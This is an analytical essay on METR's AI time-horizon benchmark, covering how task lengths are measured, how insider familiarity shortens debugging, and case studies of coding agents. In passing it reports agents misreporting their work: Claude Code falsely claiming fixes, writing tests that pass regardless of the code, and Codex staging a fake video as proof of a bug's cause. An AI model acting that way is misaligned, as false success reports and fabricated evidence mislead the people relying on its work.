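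Which of them has the better case depends on how much growth the error is spread over. Kwa's reply holds up well for the period from 2019 to early 2025, when the recorded horizon grew by a factor of 3,300, or 11.7 doublings. If the shortest lengths are accurate and the longest are five times too long, correcting the error would remove 2.3 doublings and lengthen the doubling time from 207 days to 258. Growth would be a fifth slower, but still exponential and fast.

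The same error would distort the trend far more over a single year. If it affected only newly added long tasks, a recorded tenfold increase would really be twofold, and the doubling time would be 12 months instead of 3.6. An error that large may be unlikely, but with so few timed attempts at long tasks, METR would have trouble detecting it.

Kwa acknowledges this exception and credits it to his colleague Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks had no timed human attempts, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could have led METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. The reply therefore applies to random errors, to errors that affect all tasks equally, and, when the trend covers many years, to moderate errors in the lengths of the longer tasks. It does not apply to the recent trend, which forecasters most want to extend.

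Estimated task lengths have probably distorted a short METR trend before, on SWE-bench Verified. The doubling time there was about half the 143 days that METR found for 2024 models on its own tasks. In a comment on Transformer, which published the article, Witkin says that many of the human times in other benchmarks people cite in METR's support are also guesses, so similar trends on those benchmarks may reflect the same errors.

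Kwa's argument about the human times also leaves out errors in measuring the agents' performance. About a third of HCAST tasks have public solutions, according to Witkin, and models may have memorised some of them in training. Memorisation could raise success rates on some tasks and not others, however carefully METR timed the baseliners.

Witkin and ErnestScribbler disagree about whether the recorded task lengths are too short or too long, partly because they have different people in mind. The recorded length is probably too short for a typical contractor, who might fail a long task altogether, and probably too long for a specialist who already knows the system. Witkin's main evidence that it is too long for specialists is a small trial on METR's own code, in which its maintainers worked 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors.

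## How much faster is someone who already knows the system?

The trial that Witkin relied on comes from an appendix to METR's first paper. It is probably the most direct measurement of how much familiarity speeds up software work, although it compares times on only four tasks.

Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from an internal repository that METR used to analyse its evaluation results. An issue is a short description of a bug or a change that someone wants. One contained two unrelated requests, so they split it, making six tasks. METR's staff had to do this work anyway, and the models couldn't have seen the solutions in training. The researchers recorded how long the maintainers took, gave issues to contractors and ran three AI models on all six tasks.

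Maintainers then scored the solutions as if reviewing a colleague's code. A solution got 1 if they could merge it as it was, 0.75 if it had only trivial flaws, 0.25 if it needed minor changes first, and 0 if it needed fundamental rework.

| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | Ratio of times | Best model's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 16 | 0.88 |
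| Issue 8 | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 5.7 | 0 |
| Issue 9, first part | 235 min | none | – | – | 0 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min (slight variant) | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| Issue 10 | 20 min | none | – | – | 0 |
| Issue 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 19 | 0.02 |

The familiarity factor is the time an able newcomer needs for a task divided by the time an insider needs. A factor of 1 would mean that knowing the system makes no difference. For issue 1, the factor is 81/5, or about 16.

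Issue 1 was an error message from a plotting step that could not find a file. The message included the names of the step and the missing file, so a maintainer who knew how the steps fitted together had little left to find out. Contractors often did not know the tools and techniques used in the code. Kwa and colleagues give "what is DVC?" (a tool for managing data and the steps that process it) and "what is bootstrapping again?" as typical questions.

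Issue 8 consisted of a title and one sentence, which said that the bootstrap did not reweight runs. A maintainer would know which weights this meant and where the code should apply them. The contractor worked for nearly two hours and submitted work that still needed changes, so the factor for finishing the job properly was higher than 5.7.

Issue 11 was the easiest for the maintainers, who only had to write simple comments in ten files. The contractor needed an hour and a half, and the models failed in all 30 or so runs.

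Kwa and colleagues concluded that the contractors' times predicted the models' results better than the maintainers' times did. Three of the tasks took a maintainer five minutes each. If that were their true length, OpenAI's o1, which had a time horizon of about 39 minutes on METR's main tasks, should have passed nearly all its runs on them. It did well on two and scored zero on the third, issue 11. METR's curve predicts roughly this kind of mixed record for tasks that take 69 to 93 minutes. But the models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how current agents would do.

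### What four ratios can support

Each task had one contractor time, so at most four contractors took part. The maintainers' times look rounded to the nearest five minutes. If the "five minutes" on issue 1 was anything from 2.5 to 7.5, the factor was between 11 and 32. Whoever wrote an issue may have worked out the cause before timing began, and the maintainers may have been better engineers. The comparison shows that the gap can exceed tenfold on short tasks in specialised code, but it can't establish a typical factor.

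The gap also depends on the kind of work. METR had contractors and maintainers score solutions, which took contractors eight minutes on average and maintainers three and a half, a ratio of only 2.3. But the maintainers agreed with each other much more, with scores that correlated at 88% to 91%, compared with 50% to 60% for the contractors.

The extra time the contractors needed varied less than the ratios did. It was 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes, even though one of the tasks took a maintainer four times as long as the others. The contractors seem to have needed about 80 minutes to learn how the repository works, regardless of the task's length. If so, the familiarity factor should shrink as tasks get longer.

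Estimates of how long a contractor would take on the untested first part of issue 9 depend heavily on whether unfamiliarity adds a fixed amount of time or multiplies the time needed. A maintainer took 235 minutes. If contractors always needed 80 extra minutes, one would take about five and a quarter hours, or 1.3 times as long. If they always took 12 times as long, roughly the average of the four ratios, one would take 47 hours.

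METR's check of SWE-bench Verified provides some evidence that unfamiliarity adds a fixed amount of time to a task, because the benchmark's time estimates assume some familiarity with the code. METR's contractors tried four issues estimated at under 15 minutes, and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Their geometric mean is 33 minutes, over eight times the 3.9 minutes METR uses for that category. On two issues estimated at one to four hours, contractors averaged 132 minutes, only 1.1 times METR's figure of 120. However, nobody timed engineers who knew the code, and 3.9 minutes is just the middle of a range.

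For ordinary changes of a few hours, the better guess seems to be that newcomers need a fixed amount of extra time. That amount would not be 80 minutes for every system, and Kwa and colleagues note that junior engineers often take weeks to become useful at a new company. The extra time may also not be fixed when a fault takes days to locate, because an insider who recognises the symptoms can skip the search.

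### How much of the gap is general skill?

The best-known figure for differences between programmers comes from an experiment in which everyone worked on their own code. *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1968) tested whether people debug faster with direct access to a computer or when they have to submit each run and wait two hours. The twelve subjects, who had an average of seven years' experience, each wrote and debugged two programs, one to evaluate algebraic equations and one to find the only path through a 20-by-20 maze.

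Debugging time ran from when a program compiled without serious errors until it handled a standard set of test inputs correctly. The slowest person took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took six, a ratio of 28 to 1. For the maze program, the times were 26 hours and one hour.

Each of the twelve people was debugging a program they had just written, so familiarity with the code can't explain much of the spread. General skill probably explains more, but part of the spread comes from the programs themselves, because someone who writes a messier program has more to debug.

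Prechelt (1999) explains in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* that the ratio of 28 to 1 is also wrong, because it mixes people who had direct access to the computer with people who had to wait for their results. Within either group, the largest ratio was 14 to 1. Three of the twelve people had also written in assembly language, which is much closer to the machine's own instructions than the recommended high-level language. Without them, the ratio drops to 9.5 to 1.

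Prechelt's broader objection is that the ratio of the slowest person's time to the fastest's grows as more people take part, because a larger group is more likely to include someone even slower. He proposed dividing the median time of the slower half of a group by the median time of the faster half. In the more variable of the experiment's two groups, this ratio is 3.3 for debugging the algebra program and 2.4 for the maze program.

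Prechelt then collected 1,491 work times from 614 people in other software experiments. The slower half typically took about twice as long as the faster half, but the ratio was smaller for most kinds of task other than writing programs. It did not rise with task length. *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) describes a similar pattern among Java programmers in another of Prechelt's datasets. The slowest took 17 times as long as the fastest, but the person at the 75th percentile took only 2.6 times as long as the person at the 25th.

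Many of the people in Prechelt's larger collection were computer science students, who probably had more uniform training than working programmers. Most of the experiments also included people who stopped before their solution was fully correct. But Prechelt cites a field study by DeMarco and Lister of 166 professionals from 35 organisations, in which the ratio was 1.9.

A factor of two for skill would not explain METR's result. Even if all the maintainers were typical of the faster half of engineers and all the contractors of the slower half, dividing the four ratios by two to correct for skill would leave familiarity factors of about 3 to 9. This correction is probably too large, because Kwa and colleagues consider their contractors much more skilled than the average software engineer. Skill alone could produce one ratio of 16 if the maintainer were unusually fast and the contractor unusually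 slow, but it is less likely to explain three ratios of 14 or more.

Researchers can also study skill by giving everyone a system that none of them knows. In *Individual Differences in Program Comprehension Strategies in Unfamiliar Programming Systems*, Ko and Uttl briefly introduced people with varying programming expertise to a statistical programming environment, then gave them a 20-minute debugging task. Ko and Uttl identified three strategies for understanding the program. Nobody had used the environment before, so differences in how people worked had to come from something else, such as their general expertise.

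To isolate the effect of familiarity, researchers would need to hold skill constant. They could ask the maintainers of two projects to fix issues in both, so that each person is an insider on one project and a newcomer on the other. An engineer who is generally fast would be fast on both.

Some AI benchmarks have included estimates of how long tasks take people of different skill levels. Terminal-Bench tests agents on work in a command-line terminal, including debugging and system administration. According to its format guide, *Terminal-Bench Task Design*, each task file has one field for an expert's estimated time and another for a junior's. The guide's only example, creating a file that contains "Hello, world!", is estimated at one minute for both. Neither the guide nor Terminal-Bench's announcement of version 4.0 gives a typical ratio between expert and junior times. Harbor, the framework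 that runs version 4.0, has since replaced the old task file with a new format.

Even a full set of these estimates would not show how much faster familiarity with a system makes someone. An expert in system administration may never have seen the machine in the task, while a junior employee may have looked after it for a year.

### Debugging fresh mistakes and old ones

Watching people work gives a better idea of where familiarity saves time. For *What constitutes debugging?*, Alaboudi and LaToza (2023) watched 30 hours of live-streamed programming by 11 professionals on open-source projects. They identified 89 debugging episodes, each running from when the developer began investigating a defect until they fixed it or stopped.

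The developers took a median of three minutes on defects they had just created or triggered while working, and a median of 29 minutes on defects already listed in a project's issue tracker. They also gave up on half of the listed defects, compared with 14% of the fresh ones, so the real gap in time to a fix is probably larger than the gap between these medians.

This tenfold difference doesn't measure the effect of familiarity, because the two sets of defects are not equally hard. Developers fix easy mistakes on the spot, and the defects that reach an issue tracker are ones somebody missed or couldn't fix. A defect's category also doesn't show who wrote the faulty code.

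But the way the developers worked suggests that familiarity matters. Someone whose program breaks right after an edit can start by checking that edit. Developers spent a median of 9% of their time moving through code without changing it when working on fresh defects, compared with 19% on listed defects. They consulted documentation or other outside resources in 15% of the episodes with fresh defects and in all of those with listed defects.

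The longest quarter of debugging episodes accounted for 79% of all debugging time, while episodes in the shortest quarter typically lasted half a minute. Familiarity can therefore save a lot of time overall only if it shortens the long episodes.

General experience didn't always make up for unfamiliarity with a system. One developer had contributed to open-source projects for eight years but struggled to repair a task automation tool because he didn't know how the program created a certain object. He searched the code and guessed which function to call. In a separate interview, another developer said he used a project's change history to find out who had written the code, then asked that person why it worked as it did and what it was meant to achieve.

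### What the insider knows

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought this kind of knowledge was the main product of programming. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argues that programmers build a theory of how their program deals with some part of the world, and that the code and documentation are secondary. He uses "theory" as the philosopher Gilbert Ryle did, to mean the ability to do something well and also to explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

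Naur says such a programmer can do three things beyond what the documents contain. They can explain which part of the world each part of the program corresponds to, and why each part of the program is the way it is. When someone wants a change, they can also see how it resembles what the program already does, and so where it belongs.

One of Naur's examples is a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full-time for several years, since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any further documentation that would help. Other programmers, who ran particular installations with full documentation and guidance from the producer, regularly got stuck on problems that the first group could solve easily.

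The maintainers who fixed METR's issues in five minutes probably drew on similar knowledge of where things were, what people had already tried and which part of the system to suspect.

A team could write much of that down, including how to run the program, what each file does, why a strange-looking piece of code exists, which repairs failed, and the symptoms and causes of past faults. For issue 8, a few sentences on which weights to use and where to apply them might have saved the contractor much of the two hours.

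Recognising that a new fault resembles an old one is harder to pass on when the symptoms differ. Naur argues that people can't give rules for seeing such similarities, just as they can't for recognising a face. He concludes that new programmers have to learn by working closely with people who already have the theory, and that rebuilding it from documents alone is "strictly impossible".

In Naur's other main example, one group had written a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine, and a second group wanted to extend it. The second group had the annotated code, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from the first group. Even so, several of its major proposals made no use of facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and instead added patches that would have spoiled the design. The first group saw the problem at once and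 suggested simple alternatives.

Naur's evidence is two cases, without timings, from his own experience or that of people he knew. His phrase "strictly impossible" is too strong for most everyday work. Three of the four solutions by METR's contractors were good enough to merge, and each took roughly an hour and a half or less. But these were small changes, which need much less than a complete theory of the program. Naur's claim is more plausible for redesigning a large system or finding an obscure fault in one.

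An agent needs different notes than a human newcomer does. The models METR tested already knew what DVC and bootstrapping were, so an explanation of either would have helped a contractor but not them. They struggled with the wider context of the codebase. Notes on how its parts depend on each other would probably have helped them more, if they read the notes in time. In another METR task, agents had to use an unfamiliar programming interface and were told that a file in their environment described it. Even the agents that succeeded typically began by guessing the commands, and opened the file only after they got an error.

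## Why does a hard bug have no single length in human time?

Debugging is a search for a cause, followed by a repair that is often short. Someone who recognises the symptoms can skip most of the search. People's times on a hard bug therefore tend to fall into two clusters, with short times for those who know the fault, long times for those who have to find it, and few near the average.

Searching for the cause usually takes most of the time. *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice* (Li and Coblenz, 2026) describes 12 professional developers working on 17 debugging tasks in their own projects, for about 11 hours in all. On average, the developers spent 12% of their time reproducing the problem, 57% working out what was going on, 13% writing a fix and 18% checking it. In nine tasks, the developer tried a fix and then had to go back to investigating. Four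 tasks were unfinished when the session ended, and in all four the developer was still looking for an explanation.

*What we can learn from how programmers debug their code* (2021), which surveyed 102 programmers about a fault they had recently fixed, also found that locating faults takes longer than fixing them. The repair isn't always trivial, though, since only 36% of the respondents had fixed their fault by changing a single statement.

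In one of Li and Coblenz's cases, a developer was investigating a deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever, in an operating-system kernel of more than a million lines. The developer reported knowing less than 5% of the code. After two hours and 25 minutes, including 52 minutes spent finding the change that had introduced the bug, the developer learned that the latest version already contained a fix. A colleague who knew about the fix could have mentioned it in a minute.

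Another developer worked on a crash that junior members of the team had failed to fix, said "I have seen this error before", and guessed that someone had used mismatched versions of a library. The developer found the solution through a web search, and the whole task took 12 minutes. A third developer said that fixing a bug is much harder in code that someone else wrote, and called the work "a lot more of an archaeology".

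Knowing the cause of a bug saves so much time because the cause is usually a definite fact. Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues (2017), in *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?*, had 12 professionals debug 27 real faults. According to the summary in *Theory of Troubleshooting* (2026), they gave essentially the same explanation for each fault. If everyone who succeeds reaches the same explanation, a programmer can also know it beforehand or hear it from a colleague in a sentence or two. Knowing the system also speeds up writing a new feature, but the programmer still has to write it.

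The live-streamed sessions from the previous section fit this account. In *An Exploratory Study of Debugging Episodes*, Alaboudi and LaToza (2021) report that in the shortest quarter of episodes, developers made their first edit after six seconds on average, so they almost certainly already suspected what was wrong. In the longest quarter, the first edit came after 3.2 minutes on average, and in one case after 30 minutes.

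Still, two clusters are a simplification. One of Li and Coblenz's developers didn't know the codebase but had worked on similar ones, and found the right file quickly because the same naming convention applied. People with such partial knowledge would fall between the two. None of these studies compared people who had seen a particular fault before with people who hadn't, so the clusters are inferred from how debugging works, not measured.

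### Four programmers and one bug

Suppose four equally skilled programmers each try to fix the same bug. Two of them know the fault and need five minutes each. The other two would need 40 hours, but they stop at eight, the limit for METR's baseliners. The length of the task depends on how one combines these times:

| Method | Length |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of successful attempts only | 5 minutes |
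| Geometric mean, counting each failure as 8 hours | 49 minutes |
| Geometric mean if everyone finishes | 110 minutes |
| Arithmetic mean if everyone finishes | About 20 hours |

With two programmers in each cluster, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of the short and long times. It is √(5 × 480) ≈ 49 minutes when the failures count as eight hours, and √(5 × 2,400) ≈ 110 minutes when everyone finishes. In the second case, the arithmetic mean is (5 + 5 + 2,400 + 2,400)/4, or about 1,200 minutes.

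The highest figure is about 240 times the lowest, or nearly eight doublings. At the current pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, that equals more than two years of AI progress. Every recorded time is correct, and the difference comes entirely from the choice of method.

No programmer takes 49 or 110 minutes, the figures in the middle of the table. The geometric mean is close to what an ordinary person needs when human times spread smoothly around a typical value, but here it falls in the gap between the clusters. The median doesn't help either, because any value between five minutes and 40 hours has two programmers on each side of it, and a fifth programmer would move the median all the way to one end of that range.

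Because METR averages only the successful attempts, a bug's recorded length can also depend on how many people try it. If one qualified programmer in ten knows the fault and METR gives the bug to four people, there is a 34% chance that at least one of them knows it, in which case the recorded length is five minutes. Otherwise nobody finishes within eight hours, and METR has to ask an expert for an estimate, which might well be 40 hours. With 20 people, the chance of recording five minutes rises to 88%, although nine programmers in ten would still need a full working week.

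METR avoids most tasks like this by keeping context low, but some tasks in its suite depend on special knowledge of another kind. David Rein, a co-author of METR's first paper, describes one in the podcast interview *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026). The agent gets a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm that condenses data into a short code, and has to find two inputs that produce the same code. Published attacks exist, but the solver has to know which of them apply and how to adapt them. Rein believes METR estimated this task's length without timing anyone, and says the task may require expertise slightly more than a long series of actions. Someone who has studied these attacks could start adapting one immediately, while another good engineer would first have to find and understand them.

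### A bug that stayed open for 15 years

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library. The Shamblog's *Fifteen Years in Fifty Minutes* is Shambaugh's account of the project's oldest open issue, in which three-dimensional scatter plots came out wrong on a logarithmic scale. It had been open for 15 years, and nobody who tried to fix it had succeeded.

Shambaugh had spent years working on the library's 3D code and knew roughly how to fix the bug, by applying the scale to the data before projecting it into three dimensions. But that change might be needed in dozens of places across 20,000 lines, with little sign of progress until nearly all of them were right. The existing behaviour was also poorly documented. The code for scales was also convoluted, having grown over decades, and Shambaugh didn't know it. After a full day of little progress, Shambaugh expected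 to need at least another week of full-time work, and put the problem off for years.

On 16 January 2026, Shambaugh gave the bug to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Claude Opus 4.5. After 20 minutes the agent wrongly reported that it had fixed the issue. Shambaugh looked at the plot and replied that some transformations were still missing, and the agent worked for another ten minutes. The agent needed four or five such rounds, 50 minutes in all, to get the plot right.

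About a dozen places in the code needed changes. The crucial one was several steps away from anything to do with 3D, where choosing a logarithmic scale automatically triggered a two-dimensional transformation. The library would stretch the data twice unless the 3D code overrode this. Shambaugh, who thinks it would have taken "ages" to discover, then spent a few more hours debugging and tidying before submitting the change. Matplotlib's release note, *Non-linear scales on 3D axes*, lists logarithmic and several other scales as now working in 3D.

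This bug has no single human time. It went unsolved for fifteen years, but for most of that time nobody was working on it. The day that Shambaugh spent plus the expected week gives 48 working hours or more, but most of that is an estimate by someone who was an insider on one half of the problem and new to the other. An engineer who knew both halves might have needed half a day to a day, though that is a guess based on the few hours Shambaugh needed even with a working solution in hand. METR's usual rule would give no figure, because no one had solved the bug without AI.

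The fix is surprising if the task's length is measured by Shambaugh's time, but fairly ordinary if it is measured by the time of an engineer who knew both halves. METR put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes in January 2026. If the model's success rate falls with task length as steeply as that of the invented agent used earlier to explain the curve, it should succeed on about 13% of 48-hour tasks and 41% of eight-hour tasks.

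This case doesn't show that Opus 4.5 had a horizon of a week. Shambaugh checked the plot after every round and told the agent what was still wrong. Nobody does this in METR's evaluations, and if the run had ended when the agent first reported success, it would have counted as a failure. People are also more likely to write about an agent that solves a famous bug than about one that doesn't.

### A four-hour job that the agent could not finish

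Around the same time, a programmer who posts on the forum LessWrong as faul_sname raced Claude Code, apparently running the same model, on a task at work and expected to lose.

The job involved a web service with more than a million lines of code. Its server started the program afresh for every request, and faul_sname was considering a new server that would keep parts of the program in memory between requests. Data left in those parts could then leak from one request into the next. The task was to list every place where this could happen and write tests that demonstrated the leaks.

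faul_sname finished in about four hours, despite frequent interruptions to give Claude further instructions. After seven hours and 100 million tokens, Claude was still not done, though it had announced several times that it was. Its first two tests would have failed whatever the code did. It also missed the example of a leak that faul_sname had included in the instructions. Later it wrote two search scripts, combined their results into a list that turned out to be empty, and concluded that there were no leaks of that kind.

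Claude got stuck on collecting all the objects that would stay in memory, along with everything they depended on. faul_sname did this in about 40 lines of code and compared it to a medium-difficulty exercise on LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles. The task required no understanding of the application's own logic.

faul_sname kept going to see whether Claude would get there eventually. It built a 4,000-line system around an existing code-analysis tool, and to faul_sname's surprise the system worked. Then it had trouble simulating a web request, although there are many public examples of the two main steps. Once it had a template for this, it made good progress on what faul_sname had expected to be the hardest part. With some prompting, it wrote valid tests for five of the seven leaks for which faul_sname had managed to write one. It also demonstrated one of four suspected leaks that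 faul_sname had not been able to expose.

The obvious human time for this job, four hours, is that of someone who works on the codebase. faul_sname thought the task needed little specific context. If an able newcomer needed about 80 extra minutes, as METR's contractors did on its own repository, the length would be five hours and 20 minutes. At either length, the same curve gives Opus 4.5 roughly even odds of success, so its failure is unremarkable by METR's measure. Uncertainty about human time matters far less here than for the Matplotlib bug, because knowing any single hidden fact would not have reduced this job to minutes.

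The case also counts against the idea that agents fail mainly because they don't know the system. Claude handled the application's logic well but struggled with the routine programming, when unfamiliarity should have caused the opposite. The template does show that a small piece of missing know-how can hold up a lot of work, but this know-how concerned a public framework, not the private code.

faul_sname drew a different lesson. A 50% success rate on four-hour tasks could mean that an agent has a 92% chance at each of eight half-hour steps, since 0.92 multiplied by itself eight times is about 0.5. Or it could mean that the agent manages nearly all half-hour steps but almost never manages a few rare ones, which turn up in about half of four-hour tasks. faul_sname's experience suggests the latter. If that is right, the total human time gives only a rough idea of whether an agent will fail,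 because what matters is whether the task contains one of the rare steps.

### Whose time should count?

Rein says METR wants to time the people one would naturally expect to do a task, and that timing random people would tell us little because they don't do this work. One would naturally expect the maintainers of a private system to fix its bugs. But METR hires people who have never seen the system, so its stated aim and its procedure lead to different lengths for the same bug. METR could use at least five conventions, and each is useful for something.

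The best expert's time measures the work that remains when there is nothing left to discover. Rein comes close to this idea when he says that METR wants to "factor out" expertise and measure something like the number of actions a task requires. Factoring out expertise makes sense for a long project that any competent engineer could do, but with a hard bug it removes most of the task and leaves only a five-minute edit.

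Daniel Filan raised a similar worry when he interviewed Rein. People who can solve a simple differential equation may do it about as quickly as people multiply 67 by 34, but far fewer people can solve the equation. Timing only those who succeed could therefore make hard tasks look easy. Rein agreed that difficulty for people matters, but said other benchmarks already measure it.

Using a typical professional's time avoids relying on rare specialists, and it works well when most people's times are close together. Rein gives the example of a short script that processes a small data file, which might take an experienced data scientist a few minutes and someone more junior 15 to 30. Any figure in that range would be roughly right. In the example of the four programmers, however, the typical time would be five minutes if 60% of professionals knew the fault and 40 hours if only 40% did. A small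 change in who counts as a professional could therefore change the task's length by a factor of 480.

A third option is to include the time spent learning. This treats insiders and newcomers more equally, because the insider who needs five minutes today may have spent a week on the same fault last year. It also seems fair to an agent that starts with no knowledge of the system. But people use what they learn more than once. If a team meets the same fault ten times, taking 40 hours the first time and five minutes each time after, the average is about four hours. It is also unclear when to start counting. METR starts timing when the baseliner gets the instructions, so its times include learning about the project but not the years spent learning to program.

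For an employer who wants to know how much labour an agent would save, the best figure is the arithmetic average over everyone who might get the task. If the four programmers were equally likely to get the bug, it would take 20 hours on average. But managers don't assign work at random. If the bug went to someone who knew the fault three times out of four, the average would be about ten hours, and it would rise again if one of those people left the company. The average therefore depends on the employer as well as the bug. Estimating it also requires a large sample, since a few very long attempts account for most of the total.

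A hard bug has no single price either, because the price depends heavily on bargaining and on how many specialists there are. At $100 an hour, five minutes of work costs about $8 and 40 hours costs $4,000. A specialist who knows the fault could charge anything between those amounts and still save the customer money compared with hiring a newcomer. Many bugs have no price at all, including Matplotlib's, which was open to any volunteer. If agents learn to fix a certain kind of bug cheaply, its price will fall, so a horizon measured in dollars could stay the same while the agents improved.

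The same ambiguity affects claims about how much AI speeds up work. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes using agents to estimate how many users hit a software problem for each one who contacts support. Luu guesses that without agents the analysis would have taken hours for someone who already knew all the systems, and a couple of days for Luu, who didn't. With agents it took perhaps 15 minutes of Luu's time. If "hours" means four and "a couple of days" means 16 working hours, the speed-up is 16-fold relative to the expert and 64-fold relative to Luu working without agents.

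Luu considers many such ratios meaningless because people wouldn't have done the work at all without agents. Luu compares them to the claim of a driver who covers 20,000 miles a year and says they saved 6,000 hours by not walking.

For a hard bug, a task suite should probably record both how long a skilled newcomer needs, with an allowance for failed attempts, and how long an insider needs. A large gap would indicate that the length depends mostly on what the person already knows. One commenter on LessWrong has proposed measuring the missing knowledge directly, by finding the shortest hint that would enable a solver who can follow a chain of logic but isn't very clever to complete the task. For the four programmers' bug, the hint might be a single sentence. The commenter admits that finding the shortest hint is hard.

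### What the agent already knows

An agent's familiarity with bugs differs from any person's. Language models are trained on huge amounts of public code, documentation and discussion, so an agent may recognise far more publicly documented faults than any one engineer has met. For example, the solution to the mismatched library versions in Li and Coblenz's study was on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, so a current agent would probably fall in the five-minute cluster for that bug.

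An agent working on a company's private billing system may know the programming language and the database well, but not why a certain field is sometimes empty or which repairs failed last year. It has to learn this from the code or from notes, and may have to start again in the next session unless someone saves what it learned. Public documentation can have gaps too. *Theory of Troubleshooting* reports that in the experiment by Böhme and colleagues, the professionals found four of the 27 faults very difficult to diagnose because some flags, functions or data structures were undocumented. An agent's wide reading would be less of an advantage with such faults.

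Matplotlib's code and the long discussion of the bug were public, so Opus 4.5 had probably seen both halves of the problem in training, whereas Shambaugh knew only one. The agent could not have remembered the answer, because nobody had found it. Shambaugh credits the agent's expertise in the other half, but it also read the code during those 50 minutes, and we can't tell how much it knew beforehand. Agents can search 20,000 lines much faster than people because they read faster. Reading speed helps little when the search means waiting for a rare failure to happen again.

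Familiarity can change an agent's results a great deal even when its general skill stays the same. If the invented agent with a 50% horizon of 128 minutes is given many bugs like the four programmers', each with a recorded length of 110 minutes, the curve predicts that it will fix 53% of them. But when the agent recognises the fault, it faces a five-minute task and succeeds 94% of the time, and when it doesn't, it faces a 40-hour task and succeeds 7% of the time.

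| Share of faults the agent recognises | Bugs it fixes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 16% |
| 50% | 51% |
| 90% | 86% |

The prediction is accurate when the agent recognises half the faults, as the four programmers did. It is far too low if the agent has read about most of them, and far too high if the agent is working on a private system. A horizon measured on publicly documented faults would therefore overstate what the agent can do with private ones. Uneven familiarity might also partly explain why GPT-5 always succeeded on some of METR's tasks and always failed on others of similar length, although differences in general skill could produce the same pattern.

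An agent can also appear to recognise a fault that it has misidentified. When Luu asked agents to explain when a bug had been introduced, they were completely wrong perhaps half the time. Making them run code to check their explanations removed most of the errors. In an earlier case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex named several wrong changes as the cause of a bug, then settled on a plausible one. When Luu asked for proof, Codex produced a convincing video of the bug appearing after that change, but it had staged the bug in an artificial browser environment.

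People also guess wrong. One developer in Li and Coblenz's study had four possible causes in mind but worked through the system in order, "just to try to not to jump to conclusions". Familiarity puts someone in the short cluster only if they recognize the bug correctly. A confident mistake may be worse than ignorance because it ends the search before the bug is fixed, as it did when Claude stopped after its first 20 minutes on Matplotlib.

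### Does difficulty have a length at all?

In *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025), Adam Scholl objects to measuring difficulty in time. He points out that Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to say that Amundsen's achievement was three fifths as hard. Digging a canal by hand, factoring an enormous number and persuading a hostile leader to end a war are difficult in different ways, and Scholl doubts that time can serve as a common unit for them. A longer task is often harder if everything else is equal, but most tasks also differ in other ways.

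Scholl also suggests testing the idea on people. If a time horizon is a good measure of ability, it should help describe what set Isaac Newton or James Watt apart from others, but Scholl can't see how it would. A commenter replied that this test isn't decisive, because AI systems may have quite different weaknesses from people.

The four programmers work in the same field, on the same hard bug, with equal skill, and their times still differ by a factor of 480. This makes it less convincing for METR to answer the examples of Shannon and Amundsen by limiting the measure to software, as it mostly does. Another commenter on Scholl's essay says more generally that difficulty often depends on who is solving the problem, since some contest mathematics is easy for people who know the right technique and very hard for everyone else.

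A trend can still hold even if time and difficulty aren't the same thing. One commenter compares METR's result to scaling laws, the observed pattern in which a language model's prediction error falls as developers use more computing power and data. No one has derived from first principles why lower error should go with better performance on so many practical tasks, but it does. Similarly, if agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer, averaged over a couple of hundred tasks, researchers can track progress even though some of the individual lengths make little sense.

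Scholl accepts that a measure can be useful for prediction without corresponding to anything fundamental, but thinks the evidence for scaling laws is stronger than the evidence for a time-horizon trend. Scholl also doubts that either helps much in predicting when AI will reach transformative abilities.

The reply is a good defence of the trend within METR's kind of software task. A bug recorded at five minutes instead of 20 hours is one bad point among many, and such errors need not change the doubling time much if they are equally common at every length. The defence weakens if hard searches make up a growing share of the longest tasks, because the recorded lengths would then depend increasingly on who happened to know the answer. It also doesn't help a manager who wants to know whether an agent can fix a particular fault. The manager would do better to ask whether the agent has read anything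 that would let it recognise the cause, and how it could check that it was right.

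## Does human time predict which tasks agents fail?

Human time predicts failure well across tasks that range from seconds to many hours, but much less well among tasks of similar length. On the tasks in METR's first paper, the logarithm of human time explains 83% of the variation in models' average success rates. Without the SWAA tasks, the shortest in the suite, it explains 51%. A reader calculated the 51% figure in the comments on *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post that shash42 published on the forum LessWrong in December 2025.

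A METR researcher replied that a narrower range of lengths gives a lower figure. If every task took a person 47 minutes, agents would still do better on some than on others, but length could explain none of the difference. METR built the SWAA tasks partly for this reason, so that a real relationship would show up clearly. This is a fair test of whether the relationship exists, but someone who wants to know whether an agent can do a particular four-hour job learns little from the fact that agents do better on three-second jobs.

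### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's calculation treats human time as the difficulty of a task. Nguyen and Fithian instead used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 models, then fitted a flexible curve for how difficulty rises with human time. To test this, they repeatedly set aside about a fifth of the task families, fitted their curves to the rest, and predicted the results on the families they had set aside. The two versions of their method scored better than a variant of METR's formula on all 12 measures of accuracy.

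Over the whole suite, they found that difficulty rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time. They consider this relationship strong if human time explains about half or more of the variation in difficulty, and METR's suite meets that threshold. Individual tasks still vary widely around the curve, and tasks from the same family tend to be unusually hard or easy together.

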